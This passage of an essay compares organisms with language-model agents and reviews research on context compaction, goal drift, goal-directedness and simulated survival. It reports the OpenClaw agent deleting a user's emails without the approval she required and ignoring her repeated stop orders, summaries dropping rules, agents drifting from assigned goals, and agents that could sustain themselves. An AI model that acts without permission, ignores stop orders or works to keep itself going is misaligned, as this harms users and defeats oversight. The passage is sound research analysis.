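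Even when these choices are sensible, general damage from an intervention can make the result hard to interpret. If a drug that erased a bird's memory also made it too weak to fly, the bird would starve whether or not it needed its memory to find food. López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend comparing each intervention with one that does similar general damage and uses as much energy, but leaves the suspected part alone. The slime mould experiment came close to this, because the coating hardly changed the moulds' speed. Bacteria without CheY pass a similar check, since their growth in a well-stirred flask rules out general ill health.

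## Language-model agents, which are maintained by others

A language model is a program that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts it in a loop. The model reads a task and writes a command, and another program carries it out and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next command. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this growing text, the context, as the agent's working state, because it records observations, constraints, partial progress and unfinished subgoals.

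When a user asks a language-model agent to repair a program that prints the wrong dates, the agent can use feedback control, with failed tests as the measured error. It might run the program's tests, find that three fail, edit a file and run the tests again. If a fourth test now fails, that result also enters the context, and the agent can undo the edit.

Researchers can remove or replace almost any part of a language-model agent and restart it from the same point, which nobody can do with a bacterium.

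| Part | What it contributes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers set by training | General skills and tendencies | Nothing chooses the next command, though another model can take over the task |
| Context | The request and the steps so far | The agent has only its weights and whatever is in its files |
| Files and notes | Finished work and reminders | The agent has only what is still in its context |
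| Tools | Ways to observe and change things | The model can write commands, but they have no effect |
| The loop | The return of results to the model | The model writes one reply and stops |

In the example, the context contains the earlier test results, which are a trace of past inputs, and the user's request, which is a record of the target. The record of progress is mostly in the edited files. The weights usually stay fixed during a task, so they carry a trace of the model's training but not of the task.

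### Clearing the context

When its limited context is nearly full, most agents write a summary, discard the rest and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction disrupts a task. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and interrupted each one a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then condensed the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent continued from the summary, with only as many further actions as the original run had used.

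The agent finished 57 per cent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 per cent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The tight limit on actions may explain some of the failures, since even an agent that has lost nothing can fail because of one wasted step. But the limit doesn't easily explain why success in web searches fell from 53 per cent after an early interruption to 35 per cent after a late one, while success in programming rose from 64 to 86 per cent.

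A search agent's findings exist mainly in its context, so a late summary can lose more of them. A programming agent has already saved much of its progress in files. To test this, Chen and colleagues restarted programming tasks at the three-quarter point with no history and no summary. The agent finished 72 per cent of them from the partly completed files, but only 16 per cent from the original files when allowed the same small number of actions. Like the slime mould's trail, the files preserve the effects of earlier behaviour outside the agent.

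Bad summaries caused two kinds of failure. If a summary left out finished work, the agent often repeated it until it ran out of actions. If a summary presented a guess as fact, the agent was more likely to stop too early. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long command-line tasks, describes the first problem on a larger scale. Mismatched settings caused 98.3 per cent of attempts at a full summary to fail, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30 as agents repeated completed work. Someone who saw only the longer runs might have mistaken them for greater persistence.

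### Losing part of the target

A target can include limits on how to reach it. "Remove the old messages, but only after I agree" has a smaller target set than "remove the old messages". An agent that loses the second half of the request can therefore remove the messages without the user's agreement and still fully meet the goal it has left.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild two existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no implementation derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

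An agent that has lost a rule may still happen to follow it, so these figures don't show how often agents broke the rules. For the two models with the largest contexts, task scores hardly changed when compaction came earlier and so happened more often. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its own files, whereas a rule that was only in the context is gone. Task scores can therefore stay high while the agent's target changes.

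In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to Goldman (2026) in *Fortune*, Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one. Simon Willison, who writes about language models, quotes her explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction.

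The lost instruction explains why the agent started but not why it continued. Within three minutes, Yue sent it three orders to stop, but it kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer. A working loop also has to let new instructions change what the agent does next.

### Making full use of an ability

An agent may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

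GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

The achievable result is what the agent would get if it fully used its measured abilities. A score of 1 means it achieved this result, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The mouse in the earlier example finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. If its nose is right only 80 per cent of the time, it is doing all it can and scores 0.3/0.3, or 1. If its nose could find the cheese every time, it scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives the same score in both cases because it doesn't take the mouse's abilities into account.

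Everitt and colleagues tested models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves the error.

To estimate the achievable result, they gave each model a separate test in which it only had to find the height of one block. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated agent's towers average 17, and the model's own towers average 16.5. The model's towers are 1.5 centimetres taller than random ones, and the simulated agent's are 2 centimetres taller, so the model scores 1.5/2, or 0.75.

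Other tasks required the agent to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions it also had to build the towers. In those versions, one in five of its commands was replaced with a random one, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so it scored lower than they did.

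The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill with one kind of tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level it could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly by making a tower of up to 15 blocks collapse partway through. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher scores tended to rebuild more.

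The measure relies on a short, separate test to bring out a model's full ability. If a model also stops measuring too soon in that test, the estimate of what it can achieve is too low and its score is too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Training that rewards short answers could make a model stop early, and a low score would then reflect a conflict between that habit and the prompted goal rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

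Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, and all the models they used have since been replaced by newer ones. Nobody seems to have published the same tests on current models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* continues the work with different methods. It first tests an agent's abilities, then alters the agent's surroundings or adds further goals. It also uses the agent's internal activity to decode its planned moves and its map of the surroundings. This helps to identify an agent that moves sensibly according to a mistaken map, which would be marked down if it were scored on results alone.

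### Task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

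These hours describe the person's work, not the agent's. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand would take someone days, but a computer does it instantly, without needing to persist. A model can also keep trying steadily at a short task and still fail because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

A long horizon is still indirect evidence of persistence, because a long task usually gives an agent many chances to go wrong, and the agent can finish only if it recovers from most of its mistakes. A more direct test would be to disturb agents of similar ability halfway through the same task, for example by moving a file they need, and compare how many recover.

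### Goal drift

Agents can also move away from an assigned goal while still working competently, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied it with a simulated investment fund. They first instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares served one goal or the other. The agent then received news reports and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to change.

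The main drift score measures how much this pressure reduced the proportion of its budget that the agent put into suitable shares. If the proportion falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the opening instruction simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling them that the stated goal was their only goal greatly reduced the drift.

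In a harder version, agents first had to pursue profit as a means of cutting emissions later. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after switching to cutting emissions, even after 64 rounds of seeking profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments) of context. However, it sometimes failed to sell shares it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

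To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a single token repeated to the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the opening instruction was probably not the main problem. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of such replies, as if the agents were copying what they appeared to have done before. This pattern resembles the error of the infants who reach for a toy's old hiding place, but the evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

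Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 rounds of pressure, all the newer models kept to the profit goal with almost no drift. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted.

They then had each newer model continue from the context of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept going in the wrong direction. Other models often seemed to identify the right goal without fully returning to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put patients in order, most models recovered from the same kind of handover. The effect of an inherited context therefore depends on both the task and the model.

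In another experiment, Menon and colleagues tested where the target is stored. After 15 rounds, they changed the opening instruction from maximising profits to minimising emissions and left the rest of the context alone. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch. Turning a thermostat's dial is enough to change its target, but the written goal only partly determined these two agents' targets. Their own earlier actions, which were still in the context, apparently also had an influence. The agents may have copied those actions or treated them as evidence of what the user really wanted.

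The weights can also make an agent more likely to pursue some goals than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models with instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents abandoned instructions that opposed these values much more readily than instructions that supported them, and violations tended to increase as the context grew. Clearing the context would remove the accumulated arguments but not any preference that came from training.

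### Avoiding death in a simulation

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they use up energy and die when it runs out. The agents can gather food, share it, attack one another and reproduce, and nobody tells them to stay alive. In one test, the experimenters told the agents to fetch treasure from across a strip of lethal poison, and many gave up the task.

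One explanation is imitation. Language models learn from text full of people and fictional characters who avoid poison, so a model that continues such text plausibly will often make its character avoid it too.

An agent may also try to stay alive because it can't fetch the treasure, its assigned task, if it dies. This would explain looking for a way around the poison, but not giving up, unless the agent expected to die before it reached the treasure.

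Neither explanation requires the behaviour to maintain the system that produces it, and in this simulation it doesn't. The model runs on electricity, and the energy in the simulation is only a number. When that number reaches zero, the weights are unchanged, the computer keeps running, and the experimenters can immediately give the same model a new character. Avoiding poison does prolong the character's existence, but even if we treat the character as the system, it makes none of the things it depends on, including the rules of the simulation and the model that chooses its moves.

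Rewording the instructions would help show whether the agents are mostly imitating stories about survival or protecting their ability to finish the task. The new instructions could call energy "blue points", say that an agent's turn ends when it has none, and never mention life, death or poison. If the agents are mostly imitating, they should become less cautious. If they are protecting their ability to finish the task, they should stay cautious, but only until another agent is certain to finish it for them.

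### When the operator stops paying

A language-model agent stops running if its operator stops paying for the computer. But its weights and files can stay on a disk, and if someone pays again a month later, it can continue from its last saved step.

Some agents do a little of their own upkeep, such as tidying their notes, freeing disk space or restarting a crashed program, usually in order to complete a task. An agent could go further by selling translations and using the money to rent the computer it runs on. Its activity would then secure one of the conditions it needs, just as a candle flame draws in the air it needs to burn. But people would still build the chips, run the power station and train the model, so the agent would be far from making its own parts the way a cell does.

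The answer also depends on where the system ends. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) points out that people who say a model knows something may mean the weights alone or the whole workflow around them. An even wider boundary could include a whole company, with its staff, computers and agents. Customers' fees pay for electricity, repairs and training the next model, so the company partly maintains itself. As with the bee and its colony, though, the company's goal of staying in business doesn't give a goal to the agent that answers a customer's email.

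Sunehag also suggests that large groups of agents could develop their own commitments as they organise their work, including one to keeping the group going. Such a group might direct more and more work towards sustaining itself. This would be closer to self-maintenance than anything a simulated character does, although the group would still depend on hardware that others build and power.

### Whether an assigned goal is enough

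Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a machine is an agent. The architectural approach, which resembles physiology, is to start with clear cases of agents and examine what internal organisation lets them act. The behavioural approach, which resembles fieldwork on an unknown species, is to consider whether the system's behaviour makes sense only if one treats it as acting.

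*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes defining agents by what they can do. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its surroundings, pursue objectives in several steps, and keep a representation of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. The objectives may come from the system or from someone else. A simple thermostat doesn't qualify because it doesn't plan. A language model that answers each question separately doesn't qualify either, but the same model can if it runs in a loop with tools and notes.

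This is useful for comparing machines, since researchers can check each criterion without first settling what makes a goal a system's own. Bent doesn't claim to settle that question. Bent proposes a measure of "agenticness" and deliberately avoids the term "agency", which Bent takes to mean a capacity for intentional and meaningful action.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that only organisms are true agents. They define natural agency as a living system's capacity to initiate actions according to its internal norms, and they think these norms begin with self-manufacture, because the right thing for an organism to do is whatever keeps it alive. On this view, a machine's purpose comes from outside its organisation, so notes and a loop may make a language model more useful, but they don't bring it any closer to agency.

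This is a version of the argument that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, so it faces the same difficulties, such as the salmon that dies after spawning. But it identifies a real difference. Yue's agent could have deleted every message in the inbox without changing its own weights, computer or power supply.

Jaeger and colleagues also make an argument about relevance. An organism lives among countless cues, most of them ambiguous, and has to work out which ones matter before it can solve any problem. They claim that an algorithm never has to do this, because its rules already define every problem it can encounter. They also conclude that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another.

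Mutual dependence alone doesn't support that conclusion. In the toy network, the food and the substance *A* each affect how the other changes, and a computer can easily calculate what happens to both. Jaeger and colleagues reply to such cases that simulating a process is different from being one. A simulated stomach digests no food, but the distinction is less clear for choosing what matters, because an agent that picks the three urgent messages out of a thousand has made a real selection, whatever method it used.

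They could say that the agent only mimics the judgements of people whose writing it learned from. This probably explains much of its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent isn't selecting, since people also learn from others what counts as urgent. If they would give the same reply however well an agent coped with unfamiliar problems, no test of its behaviour could count against their claim, and the case for denying it agency would depend on self-manufacture alone.
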